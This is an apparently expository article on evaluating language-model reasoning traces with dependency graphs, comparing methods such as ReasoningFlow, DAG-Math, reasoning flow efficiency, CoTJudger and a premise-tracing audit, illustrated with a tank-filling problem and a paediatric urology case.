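When given the whole trace, the model tended to label steps correct. The graph probably accounts for much of the large gain on accumulation errors, because the method finds them by following arrows instead of relying on the model to detect them. But the method also wrongly flags more correct steps. With Llama 3.1 8B as the checker, overall accuracy on competition maths fell from 60.2% to 54.9%.

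The reference labels in these tests came from another model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and found problems with four of the premise labels and five of the error labels.

Mukherjee and colleagues care most about recall, the share of true premises that the model finds, because a missing premise can make a step impossible to check, while they see little harm in an extra one. GPT-4o's recall was about 90% or higher on all four sets of problems, but its precision, the share of its chosen premises that were in the reference labels, ranged from 69% to 86%. Extra arrows are a serious problem for judging integration, because three false arrows into the 16 are enough to make the listed tank trace look like an argument.

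### Why a tree is not enough

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, represent long traces as trees. Their tool, LCoT2Tree, works in five stages:

1. A language model writes a short outline of the trace.
2. The tool cuts the trace into "thoughts" at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
3. The model matches each thought to one or more steps of the outline.
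4. The model labels each thought as continuing the one before, exploring an alternative, backtracking or verifying.
5. The tool builds the tree. A thought that moves further along the outline becomes a child of the latest one. A thought that does not move further starts a new branch from an earlier point.

The tree makes dead ends and fresh starts easy to see. Its shape was also a better predictor of whether the answer was right than the length of the trace, by 5.6 percentage points on average across five models.

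But a link in LCoT2Tree means that the reasoning moved from one step of an outline to another, not that the later step used the earlier one's result. If the outline gave each of the three tank times its own step, and the tool treated each sentence as a thought, the listed trace would become an unbroken chain from 20 minutes to 30, 48 and 16, and would look as connected as the integrated trace.

Trees like this also allow each node only one parent, so they cannot show two lines of reasoning merging. The 15 in the integrated tank trace needs two parents, the 20 and the 5. A tree that linked it only to the 20 would not show that the step also uses the 5.

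A tree can also run in the other direction, with the premises joining on the way to a single answer. Researchers who study written arguments often use such trees, which can show steps merging but cannot show one result supporting two later steps. Suppose the integrated trace added a check that in 16 minutes the pumps add 320 litres and the leak removes 80, which leaves 240. The pumps' rate of 20 litres per minute would then support both the net rate of 15 and the total of 320.

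Most methods therefore use a directed acyclic graph, in which a node can have any number of arrows in and out, but no path of arrows leads back to its start. This also suits the way models write, because each step can draw only on the question and the text before it, so the arrows all point forward and cannot form a loop. Zhang and colleagues call such graphs a practical compromise, because more general graphs are harder to model and do not naturally preserve the order of the steps.

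Banfi and colleagues are an exception. They merge repeated steps into one node, which can create loops when a model returns to an earlier result. In their tests on graduate-level science questions, graphs were 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points better than LCoT2Tree at predicting whether an answer was correct, depending on the model. The two methods also split and label steps differently, so the gain may not come from merging repeated steps, which a tree doesn't do.

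### How accurate automatic graphs are

Lee and colleagues first tested ReasoningFlow by hand on 31 traces, with about 2,100 steps, that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for maths, physics and chemistry problems. Two people labelled each trace independently and agreed closely. The researchers then used language models to label 1,260 traces with about 247,700 steps. Five models wrote these traces in response to competition maths problems, graduate-level science questions and debate topics.

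A Gemini Flash model split the traces and labelled the nodes. A Gemini Pro model then took one step at a time and listed the earlier steps that step depended on, choosing from the arrow types its label allowed. The Pro model repeatedly failed to return results for 289 traces, so the Flash model drew the arrows for those. The two passes cost about $2,600 in total.

The best automatic F1 score against the human labels on the 31 traces was 0.865 for nodes but only 0.646 for arrows. The Flash model, which drew the arrows for those 289 traces, scored 0.583 on arrows. At 0.646, if precision and recall are equal, about a third of the model's arrows are wrong and about a third of the human arrows are missing. An arrow also needs the right label to count, so some of the wrong arrows may join the right steps.

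This is a serious problem for measuring integration because a merge needs several correct arrows. If a model finds each arrow with probability 0.65 and its misses are independent, it will find both arrows into the 15 only 42% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also report a much better score for arrows, 0.869. One person edited the machine's graphs for 30 of the automatic traces, and the researchers compared the graphs before and after editing. This method probably inflates the score, because an editor may leave plausible arrows that they would not have drawn themselves, and missing arrows are even easier to overlook. Lee and colleagues expect that labelling from scratch would give lower agreement.

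The lower score may somewhat understate the machine's performance, since its arrows can differ from a person's and still be defensible. But the two people who labelled each trace mostly chose the same arrows, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two scores also come from different traces. For a study that uses automatic arrows without human editing, 0.646 is the safer estimate.

### What happens to wrong steps

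Lee and colleagues used the graphs to check whether wrong steps affected the answer. A language model judged whether each reasoning step was correct, and the researchers followed the arrows from the wrong ones. In the three models with long thinking traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps never reached a final answer, 6.0% reached a correct answer, and 14.4% reached a wrong one.

These figures are equally weighted averages over six combinations of model and subject. Pooling all 8,134 wrong steps gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. But in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which does not produce long thinking traces, most wrong steps did reach an answer.

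A missing arrow could make a wrong step look unused when a later step relied on it. The researchers checked 30 wrong steps that the graphs showed as unused, and missing arrows explained only three. In most of the others, the model had abandoned an approach, corrected itself or rejected an assumption. When the researchers redrew DeepSeek-R1's competition maths graphs with GPT-5.1, the share of unused errors barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.7%. But the share that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so the split among the errors that reach an answer is much less certain.

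In a manual check of 153 steps that the judge had marked as wrong, about a fifth were not errors.

Even so, the finding is a problem for step scorers that multiply their labels. If a model makes a mistake, then corrects it by starting again, these scorers would give the whole trace a 0, even though the final argument doesn't depend on the mistake. With a graph, a scorer can score only the steps that lead to the answer.

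### What an arrow means

An arrow from one step to another can mean that the text states the later step uses the earlier one, or only that the later step could follow from it. In a well-written argument, both meanings usually give the same arrows, but in the listed tank trace they do not.

In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) draw arrows according to what a step could be derived from. For each step, they look for a set of earlier steps that, together with the question, makes it "locally derivable", where no smaller part of the set is enough. The 16 can be derived from the 20, 30 and 48 minutes, so the listed trace could get three arrows into its answer. No step in the integrated trace has that many, so the list would appear to contain the bigger merge.

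The definition could also remove arrows from both traces, because the question alone is enough to work out the 16. If that counts as a local derivation, the smallest sufficient set of earlier steps is empty, and even the integrated trace loses its arrow from the 15 to the 16. The word "locally" presumably rules out such long jumps, but someone still has to decide how long a derivation can be and still count as local.

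These arrows also depend on whether the reasoning is correct. If the listed trace ended on 17, the three times could no longer yield the answer, so the arrows would disappear, even though the change would not affect how connected the text is.

The opposite case appears in the graph-drawing prompt of *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026), which includes an example with a mistake. One claim sets x² + 2x + 15 equal to 0, and the next factors it as (x + 3)(x − 5). The factoring is wrong, so the second claim does not follow from the first, but it plainly uses the first. The prompt tells the model to keep such arrows, which is right if arrows represent stated use. But it also tells the model to include implicit dependencies, which could bring back the three arrows into the 16.

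Other instructions mix the two meanings. Mukherjee and colleagues tell their model that a step is a premise if the next step "directly relies on" its information, and that the premises should make the next step fully verifiable. These instructions conflict in the listed trace, because the last sentence does not clearly rely on the three times, but a checker could use those times to verify it. ReasoningFlow adopts the same idea of a minimal set of premises.

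*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) weights each arrow by combining a language model's confidence in it with a measure of how many words the two steps share. But shared words are weak evidence that one step uses another. For example, the first two sentences of the listed trace share most of their words, but neither uses the other.

References between sentences can mislead in the same way. *REASONINGFLOW* (Lee, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of ReasoningFlow, requires the arrows into a step to cover whatever its pronouns refer to. This works well for "The leak removes 5 of those", where "those" are the 20 litres. But the listed trace has "Pump B alone would fill it", where "it" is the tank from the sentence before. The rule would link the two sentences because both refer to the tank, although pump B's time does not depend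 on pump A's.

An arrow that means a step could follow from earlier ones helps assess sufficiency, which is whether the steps are enough for the answer. To judge whether the trace combines its steps, an arrow has to mean that the text itself uses the earlier result. Neither meaning establishes what the model relied on, which Liu and colleagues measure separately. Lee and colleagues found that their arrows matched such measurements poorly.

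A drawback of relying on stated use is that good writers leave out what readers can easily supply. "Together the pumps add 20 litres a minute" mentions neither 12 nor 8, so a very strict annotator would draw no arrows into it. A reasonable rule is that the reader may look up a value the text refers to but may not supply the inference. "Together the pumps" refers to two rates and indicates that they add up, so arrows go from both rates to the 20. In the listed trace, the "so" before the 16 minutes shows only that something earlier is supposed to support the answer. It doesn't indicate which times to use or how to combine them, so under this rule the question mark in the table stays.

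## Measuring integration from the shape of the graph

In a dependency graph, a list and an argument have different shapes, and researchers have proposed several ways to measure that difference. The calculations below count the four facts in the tank problem (240, 12, 8 and 5) and each result as nodes. The integrated trace has seven nodes and the listed trace has eight. In the listed trace, the node for 16 has no incoming arrow because the text never shows how the three times produce it.

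### Does any step go unused?

The simplest measure looks for steps that no later step uses. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) calls a graph logically closed if every node except the final answer has at least one arrow to a later step that uses it. This property, which the paper calls logical closeness, differs from closure in Chu and colleagues' sense, which is about whether the claims imply the answer. The listed tank trace has closure because its three times imply 16, but it is not logically closed because nothing uses the 20, the 30 or the 48. The integrated trace has both properties.

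A logically closed trace with the correct answer counts as perfect reasoning. The perfect reasoning rate is the average, over many traces, of

closed × correct

where each factor is 1 or 0. *DAG-Math* assumes that individual steps are correct and leaves errors inside them to other tools, so the answer is its only check on content. The egg trace, in which each calculation uses the one before but the plan is wrong, is logically closed and fails only because its answer is wrong.

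A single unused step is enough to fail a trace. The paper illustrates how strict this is with two hypothetical chains of steps that begin at the same node and end at different answers. At each step, a model picks at random which chain to extend. It ends on the right answer half the time, but the probability that it stays on the right chain throughout is only (1/2)^(L − 1), where L is the number of nodes in the chain. For ten nodes, the probability is 1 in 512.

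The researchers built a benchmark of 2,894 logically closed graphs from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, leaving out the hardest. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote a known solution as single-sentence steps and named the earlier steps that each one needed. If the graph was not closed, the model tried again, and the researchers dropped problems on which it kept failing. Harder problems gave larger graphs with relatively fewer arrows. In these graphs, the largest number of later steps relying on a single step grew faster than the largest number of earlier steps that a single step needed.

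The researchers selected these graphs because they are closed, so the graphs show what closed solutions look like, not how often models write them. To measure how often, the researchers had five models solve problems from three 2025 competitions, with 32 traces per problem. Accuracy varied widely between models, but the perfect reasoning rate was similar. The researchers also used AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, to compare two Gemini models with thinking mode on and off.

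| Model | Thinking | Correct answers | Perfect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 64.0% | 35.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 37.4% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 49.2% | 24.5% |

About a third of Flash's correct answers came with perfect reasoning when thinking was off, compared with more than half when it was on. These are older models, and the rates may be quite different for current ones.

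*DAG-Math* attributes the gap between the two columns largely to search, in which models try several directions and sometimes reach the right answer without a clean derivation. Its main example only partly supports this. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the area of a seven-sided figure in 33 steps, eight of which were counted as unused. Two of the eight stated the order of points along a line, which later steps relied on without citing. Four were side remarks. Only the last two came from a change of plan, when the model calculated the areas of two triangles for one method and then switched to coordinates.

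Length probably explains part of the gap too. Flash's perfect traces averaged 23 steps, compared with 30 for all its correct ones, and a longer trace has more steps that could go unused. If each step had an independent 3% chance of going unused, a trace with 15 steps before the answer would be closed 63% of the time, and one with 30 only 40%. A low rate can therefore come from long solutions with one stray remark as well as from lists of unconnected steps.

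The instructions also affect the result. The researchers told the models to list the earlier steps behind each new one and to make sure every step was used in a later one. A model can comply by adding an arrow that means little. When the researchers checked 50 of their benchmark graphs by hand, the only one that failed included the step "Lauren plays basketball with her friends", with an arrow to the number of baskets Lauren made. The graph was closed even though this step was irrelevant. However, scores were similar when other models drew the graphs for solutions written in ordinary prose, so the special format is probably not the main cause of the unused steps.

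### How much of the graph supports the answer?

A yes-or-no test treats one stray remark and a page of unconnected results alike. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) instead measure how much of the graph supports the solution. They start from the answer, follow the arrows backwards and count every node they reach:

support share = (answer + all nodes with a path to it) ÷ all nodes

In the integrated tank trace, all seven nodes are connected to the answer, so the share is 1. In the listed trace, nothing leads to the 16, so the share is 1/8.

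For a graph with one answer, a support share of 1 and logical closeness are the same condition. If every other node has an arrow out, following the arrows from any node must lead to the answer, because there is nowhere else to stop. The two differ in how they treat a graph that falls short. In the listed trace, four of the seven earlier nodes have arrows out, because the times depend on the given facts. A count of unused nodes would therefore give the trace some credit, although those facts lead only to the three separate times. In the geometry example, the steps leading to the two abandoned areas would likewise count as used because the areas depend on them, but the support share excludes both the steps and the areas.

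Both measures depend on whether the arrows show only the inferences a trace states. If a rater assumes the listed trace makes the combination it never states, and draws arrows from the 20, 30 and 48 to the 16, the trace becomes logically closed and its support share rises from 1/8 to 1. Neither measure then distinguishes it from the integrated trace. The measures can identify a list only if the person or model drawing the graph leaves out the inference that the trace is missing.

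Missing arrows cause the opposite mistake. If the extractor misses the arrow from the 15 to the 16 in the integrated trace, only the 240 still leads to the answer, and the support share falls from 1 to 2/7. Each of the six earlier nodes in that trace has exactly one arrow out, so the trace is closed only if the extractor finds all six arrows.

The support share can also depend on how many steps each node covers. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who likewise draw reasoning as acyclic graphs, compress each unbranched run of steps into a single node. A dead end of ten steps would then count once instead of ten times, which could raise the support share even though the text is the same.

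### Reasoning flow efficiency

The support share gives every supporting node the same weight. Berdoz and colleagues also wanted to measure how strongly the reasoning converges, so they defined reasoning flow efficiency, written η (the Greek letter eta). They treat the graph as a Markov chain, a system that moves from one state to the next with fixed probabilities. The calculation has five steps:

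1. Divide one unit of flow equally among the nodes that have no arrows in.
2. Let each node pass on everything it receives, in equal parts, along its arrows out. Flow from a node with no arrows out leaves the graph.
3. Add up the flow m(v) that passes through each node v, then divide by the total over all nodes to get its share p(v).
4. Calculate the entropy of these shares, which is highest when the flow is spread evenly: H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).
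5. Compare this with the size of the graph and the size of the solution:

η = (log |V| − H) ÷ (log |V| − log |C*|)

Here |V| is the number of nodes, and |C*| is the smallest number of claims that state the full solution. A Sudoku solution needs one claim per cell, but the tank problem needs only one claim, "16 minutes", so its log |C*| is 0. The numerator measures how far the flow is from an even spread. The denominator is the value the numerator would have if all the flow were spread evenly over the solution claims. For solved puzzles, the researchers designed η to lie between 0 and 1, with higher values for more concentrated reasoning.

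In the integrated trace, each of the four given facts starts with a quarter of the flow. The 20 receives half of the flow, from the 12 and the 8. The 15 receives that half plus the quarter from the 5, and the 16 receives all of the flow.

| Node | Flow | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 240, 12, 8 and 5 | 1/4 each | 1/13 each |
| 20 | 1/2 | 2/13 |
| 15 | 3/4 | 3/13 |
| 16 | 1 | 4/13 |

With natural logarithms, the entropy is about 1.778 and log 7 is about 1.946. So η = (1.946 − 1.778) ÷ 1.946, or about 0.086.

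In the listed trace, the 16 has no incoming arrows, so it counts as a fifth starting point, and each starting point gets 1/5 of the flow. The 240 splits its flow equally among the three times, which gives each time 1/5 + 1/15 = 4/15. The shares are 1/9 for each starting point and 4/27 for each time. These shares are almost even, and their entropy is about 2.0694, compared with log 8 ≈ 2.0794. This makes η about 0.005, roughly a seventeenth of the value for the integrated trace.

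Adding the three arrows for the unstated combination raises the listed trace's η to about 0.073, close to the integrated trace's 0.086. So η has the same weakness as the simpler measures, and most of the difference between the two traces comes from whether those arrows are included.

The formula is also a poor stand-in for integration. On a single path, every node passes all its flow to the next, so all nodes have equal shares and the entropy is as high as it can be for a graph of that size. Berdoz and colleagues, however, describe low entropy as flow concentrated on a single path. If the given facts did not count as nodes, the integrated trace would be the path 20 → 15 → 16 and the listed trace would be four separate nodes, but both would have an η of 0.

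η rises when many starting points run into few later nodes. A trace containing only "240 divided by 12 plus 8 minus 5 is 16" would have arrows from all four facts straight to the answer and an η of about 0.139, well above that of the integrated trace, although the integrated trace is longer and easier to check. Packing more into one step can also be risky. Banfi and colleagues trained a network to predict from graph shape alone whether an answer was correct, and found that its predictions of wrong answers relied more on steps that merged many threads. This is only an association, and it describes the predictor, not the model that wrote the traces, but it is a reason not to treat more merging as better reasoning.

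### What η tracked in puzzle traces

In the study behind η, Berdoz and colleagues used a benchmark of 21 kinds of logic puzzle but ran the structural analysis on only one, Tents. The solver places tents next to trees on a grid so that the number of tents in each row and column matches the clues. They analyzed 85 solved traces from three open-weight models (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 235B) on grids from 4 × 4 to 7 × 7.

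GPT-5.2 extracted the claims from each trace, and GPT-5-mini identified the earlier claims each one was based on. A program then checked the claims against the puzzle and its solution, excluding those that depended on a partly filled grid. Claim accuracy is the most reliable measurement in the study because it doesn't rely on a language model to determine whether a claim is true.

Across the 85 traces, η had a correlation of −0.05 with the number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes), so longer traces were neither more nor less efficient. Its correlation with the support share was 0.55, as expected for two measures of the same graph. Its correlation with claim accuracy was 0.37 in a comparison of structural measures and 0.33 in the main analysis.

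Simpler measures correlated more strongly with claim accuracy, but negatively: −0.67 for the number of nodes, −0.62 for the width of the graph and −0.58 for the number of tokens. The researchers attribute this mostly to difficulty, since harder puzzles lead to longer traces, larger graphs and more errors. They argue that η avoids this because its formula adjusts for size. The adjustment is incomplete, because η still fell as graphs grew, with a correlation of −0.33.

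Each model contributed several traces from only three puzzles of each size, so the 85 traces are not independent and provide weaker evidence for η than 85 independent traces would. Within individual models, the correlation between η and claim accuracy was 0.46 for Qwen3, 0.44 for DeepSeek and 0.17 for Kimi, and only Qwen3's was statistically significant. A comparison with failed traces is consistent with the main result. Ten traces that ended in a wrong solution had an average η of 0.055, compared with 0.127 for 35 correct traces on grids of the same sizes, and their support share was 0.33, compared with 0.43.

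The arrows, which represent inferences, were less reliable than the claims. The researchers inspected 200 of the extracted inferences and found 151 (75.5%) fully correct. The test was strict, since a single missing premise made an inference count as wrong. Most errors were missing premises rather than invented ones, but a missing premise can disconnect a supporting branch from the answer.

To see how much such errors matter, the researchers altered the graphs slightly and recalculated η. Removing one arrow made it vary by about 12% on 4 × 4 puzzles but under 4% on 7 × 7 ones. Adding four random arrows made it vary by 34% and 8%, respectively. Errors therefore partly average out in big graphs, but much less in graphs as small as those of the two tank traces. For example, removing the arrow from the 15 to the 16 cuts the integrated trace's η from 0.086 to 0.057.

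The choice of nodes matters even more. In one stability test, η averaged between 0.82 and 0.95 for the three models when the graphs included automatically extracted solution claims, and about 0.15 without them. The main analysis excludes these claims. Changing how the flow starts or divides had less effect on the ranking of traces, with rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 against the standard version. A single η value means very little on its own, but η can reasonably be used to compare traces that were turned into graphs by the same procedure.

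In the same study, GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the hardest puzzles and the open-weight models solved at most 1%, but much stronger models have come out since.

### Counting detours instead

Two other measures start from what a trace could do without. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *CoTJudger*, look for the shortest effective path, the shortest sequence of steps in the trace that is enough to reach a correct answer. Their redundancy ratio is the proportion of steps outside it:

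R = (all steps − steps on the shortest effective path) ÷ all steps

*CoTJudger* builds the graph by linking each step to the next, leaving out steps that GPT-5 has labelled irrelevant. It then adds shortcuts around corrections, checks and alternative attempts. It tries the paths from shortest to longest, and GPT-5 decides whether the answer follows rigorously from the steps on each one. The first path to pass is the shortest effective path.

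Like LCoT2Tree, *CoTJudger* would turn the listed tank trace into a chain from 20 to 30 to 48 to 16. The trace has no corrections or checks to skip, and the three times do imply the answer, so GPT-5 could accept the path. Because *CoTJudger* measures waste, which a list need not contain, R would then be 0 unless GPT-5 had labelled the times irrelevant. That is the best possible score, and the integrated trace would also receive it.

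Li and colleagues tested 21 models on 896 questions in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning. The average redundancy ratio ranged from 0.33 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.87 for Qwen3-Max. Comparisons between open and closed models need some care. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13 steps and 3,557 tokens per trace, while DeepSeek-R1 averaged 150 steps and 4,313 tokens. So many more steps in a similar amount of text suggests that the graphs may partly reflect how each company presents its traces or how the tool splits them.

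To check that the short paths kept the essential reasoning, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite each one without its final answer, then gave the result to the original model. The model kept its answer 95.1% of the time. This shows that the paths contain enough for a model to find the answer, but the model may be supplying a missing combination itself, as with the three tank times.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, measure abandoned attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turns a trace into a graph and marks the nodes that belong to branches the model gave up on. The failed-step fraction is

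failed nodes ÷ all nodes

A "failed" step is an abandoned step, not an incorrect one. A trace that follows one wrong plan to the end has a failed-step fraction of 0, even if its answer is wrong. Both tank traces also score 0, since neither contains an abandoned step.

The study covered ten models, 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions, with 16 traces for each question. Feng and colleagues compared traces only with others by the same model for the same question, so that differences in question difficulty could not explain the results. Traces with lower failed-step fractions were more often correct in all ten models and in both subjects. The length of a trace and the proportion spent reviewing earlier work were less consistent predictors of correctness.

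They then tested whether abandoned branches do harm. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut each off after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with a short summary in its place. The table shows how often the model reached the right answer for edits at the last abandoned branch.

| Model | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
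|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the first abandoned branch also helped both models, by about 8 percentage points. This is good evidence that a dead end can mislead later reasoning even after a model has abandoned it. But the test used only traces that had gone wrong, so it can't show how often an abandoned attempt helped a model find the right route.

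Liu and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they deleted every step that did not lead to the answer and had models answer again. In eight of ten combinations of model and question set, accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point. The share of the models' reliance on earlier text that fell on these steps also had no consistent relation to correctness. These results are compatible with those of Feng and colleagues, who deleted a dead end while the model still had to find a solution. Liu and colleagues left all the steps that led to the answer in place. An unused step may do harm while the model is searching but make little difference once it has found a solution.

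### Exploration and checking

One objection to all these measures is that good reasoning often includes steps that do not support the answer, such as failed attempts and checks of results already reached. Suppose the integrated tank trace added the check from the previous section, that in 16 minutes the pumps add 320 litres and the leak removes 80, which leaves 240. The check adds three nodes after the answer and lowers the trace's scores, even though most readers would prefer the trace with the check.

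| Trace | Nodes | Logically closed | Support share | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 7 | Yes | 1 | 0.086 |
| Integrated, with a check | 10 | No | 0.70 | 0.050 |
| Listed, no arrows into the answer | 8 | No | 0.125 | 0.005 |
| Listed, combination credited | 8 | Yes | 1 | 0.073 |

The integrated trace with a check does worse on all three measures than the list does after a generous rater supplies its missing combination. The result also depends on where the answer appears. If the trace repeated the 16 after the check, as a conclusion that relied on the check, and a grader counted the repetition as a separate final step, the grader would find the trace logically closed again.

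Banfi and colleagues tried to separate useful extra steps from wasteful ones. In traces for graduate-level science questions, they classed 6.6% of steps on average as exploration or checking and 49.0% as path inefficiency, meaning steps that were removable or in a poor order. In the longest third of traces, the figures were 19.2% and 72.6%. But they identified exploration and checking by merging repeated steps, without testing whether the repetition had helped. A check that used a new calculation, like the one above, would not count as repetition and could be classed as path inefficiency.

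Li and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the middle of a trace may help a model keep track of its reasoning. They base this on where the redundant steps occur, not on an experiment that removes them. Berdoz and colleagues found slightly higher η in traces that restated their claims more often (correlation 0.27). They think the correlation may reflect useful recaps of the puzzle's constraints.

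One reply to the objection is to score the final solution separately from the thinking trace, as *DAG-Math* does. A model may go down dead ends while thinking, but it should then present a finished derivation, and the measure applies only to that. The Gemini results fit this view, because thinking mode raised the perfect reasoning rate as well as accuracy. To judge whether the text given to a reader is an argument or a list, it is right to require that the final solution use every step.

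The reply does not cover every case. Feng and colleagues analysed only the thinking traces, so their measure does not assess the final solutions. In the study of η, models were instructed to give the finished grid without an explanation, so the thinking trace was the only reasoning to score. A final solution can also include a check, as many good mathematical solutions do.

The puzzle study by Berdoz and colleagues has a better way to handle checks. They treat verification as a second part of the graph, which contains the solution claims, everything that follows from them, and any extra premises those later steps need. They report its size relative to the part that supports the solution. Longer traces had proportionally more verification (a correlation of 0.53 with the number of tokens), which means that much of the extra text was checking.

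In the tank example, this division distinguishes a trace that checks its answer from one that only lists correct steps. In the checked trace, seven nodes support the answer and the other three verify it. In the listed trace with no arrows into the 16, seven of the eight nodes do neither. A grader who penalised only nodes that do neither would not penalise the check, but would still penalise abandoned attempts unless the trace used their failure to rule something out.

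## Checking whether support reaches back to the given facts

The support share is calculated by following the arrows back from the answer, without checking whether they start from the given facts. Suppose a model writes that a third pump adds 5 litres a minute, that this raises the tank's net gain from 15 to 20, and that 240 divided by 20 is 12. Every step leads to the answer, so the support share is 1. But the question mentions no third pump, so the answer of 12 minutes depends on an unsupported claim.

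*Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces an audit that traces each step back through its premises and accepts the step only if all of them lead to the facts in the question. The audit needs no reference answer, so it can also cover open-ended questions, such as what a doctor should do next.

### How the audit works

The question, or the description of a case, counts as step 1. For each later step, the audit considers earlier steps, alone and in pairs, as possible premises. A language model is given only the step and one set of possible premises, and chooses one of four labels.

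| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Entailment | The premises establish the step |
| Implied | The premises make the step plausible but leave a gap |
| Neutral | The premises give too little support |
| Contradiction | The premises and the step cannot both be true |

Tests of whether one text follows from another usually have no "implied" label. Kohli and colleagues added one because doctors often argue from incomplete evidence to a plausible explanation, and such arguments rarely prove their conclusions.

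The audit then discards neutral links and keeps contradictions only as evidence against a step. It keeps an implied link only if its nearest premise is one or two steps back, because a weak link over a longer distance may reflect only a shared topic. It keeps entailment links at any distance. If one premise already gives a step strong support, the audit drops pairs that add nothing to that support.

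Finally, the audit searches backward from each step. A step needs only one set of premises that works, but every premise in that set needs support of its own, all the way back to the question. The search has three main outcomes:

- **Supported:** at least one set of premises traces back completely.
- **Unsupported:** the step has possible premises, but every set contains one that does not trace back.
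- **Orphan:** no set of premises survived the pruning.

A contradicted step also fails. In the example above, the third pump would be an orphan, and both the net gain of 20 and the 12 minutes would be unsupported.

### A urology case by hand

One trace that Kohli and colleagues audited concerns a patient whose testicular pain went away by itself. The patient also has a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and meatal stenosis (a narrowed urethral opening). The table summarizes the model's claims and lists the premises that the audit found for them.

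| Step | Claim | Possible premises | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The pain was not acute and resolved gradually | 1 | Supported |
| 3 | The cause was probably benign | 1 | Supported |
| 4 | A varicocele can cause such pain | 1, or 2 and 3 | Supported |
| 5 | An emergency is unlikely | None | Orphan |
| 6 | The stenosis is not directly related to the pain | None | Orphan |
| 7 | The varicocele probably caused the pain | None | Orphan |
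| 8 | Reassure the patient and monitor | 4 and 5 | Unsupported |
| 9 | Record the stenosis and investigate if urinary symptoms develop | None | Orphan |
| 10 | No imaging or surgical referral is needed | 5 and 6, or 7 and 8, or 8 and 9 | Unsupported |

Step 8 has one possible set of premises, steps 4 and 5. Step 4 traces back to the case description, but step 5 has no premises, so the set fails and step 8 is unsupported. Step 10 has three possible sets, and any one would be enough, but all three fail because each includes at least one orphan.

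The result for step 8 therefore depends entirely on step 5, and the audit may be wrong about that step. Step 5 cites the absence of fever, blood in the urine and sudden severe pain, which appears to come from the case description. But the description is four steps back, so if the model had labelled that link "implied", the distance rule would have removed it. Step 8 would be supported if the link were restored.

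Step 8 would still be bad advice. The physicians who reviewed the trace wanted the next step to address how well the patient was passing urine, a possible operation to widen the opening, and follow-up imaging. They also faulted step 3, which the audit classed as supported, for not saying what the benign cause was, and they accepted steps 5 and 9, which the audit classed as orphans. The audit tests whether a step has support within the trace, so a step can pass and still be wrong.

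### How it compared with direct judges

Kohli and colleagues tested the audit on 916 steps from 100 solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems and on 305 steps from 40 real cases in children's urology. The mathematics came from Hard2Verify, a benchmark that labels each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. The clinical steps came from UroReason, a set in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, recommended what to do next and explained why. Two physicians labelled 160 of its steps correct, 74 incorrect and 71 uncertain. The researchers counted uncertain steps as bad too, because a vague or half-true statement can mislead a doctor.

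The comparison was with direct judges, models that read the case and the trace and mark each step good or bad. Four open-weight models served both as direct judges and as labellers inside the audit. Two rates describe the results: sensitivity, the share of good steps accepted, and specificity, the share of bad steps rejected. Balanced F1 combines them:

balanced F1 = 2 × sensitivity × specificity ÷ (sensitivity + specificity)

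The table gives the clinical results, along with the plain average of the two rates, which Kohli and colleagues did not use.

| Model | Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced F1 | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Judge | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| | Audit | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Judge | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| | Audit | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
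| Gemma 4 | Judge | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| | Audit | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | Judge | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| | Audit | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The direct judges accepted almost everything, including most of the bad steps. Four commercial models did somewhat better as judges, but even the strictest, GPT-5.4-mini, had a specificity of only 0.43. The audit rejected between half and two-thirds of the bad steps, and balanced F1 rose for all four open models. But the audit also rejected 41% to 48% of the good steps.

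That trade makes the gain look bigger than it is, because balanced F1 heavily penalises a judge that accepts nearly everything. A coin toss would accept half the good steps and reject half the bad ones, scoring 0.50, and the audit's scores of 0.55 to 0.58 are only a little better. On the plain average, where a coin toss also scores 0.50, the audit raised the scores of two models, barely changed GPT-OSS-120B's and lowered Gemma 4's. Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging directly, averaged 0.65, higher than any version of the audit. So the audit mostly made very lenient judging much stricter, and was not much better at telling good clinical steps from bad ones.

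This is partly because the physicians judged whether each step was clinically sound, not whether the trace connected it to anything. Even a perfect test of connection would therefore differ from their labels on steps like 3 and 9. Nobody labelled the connections themselves, so the accuracy of the orphan and unsupported labels is unknown.

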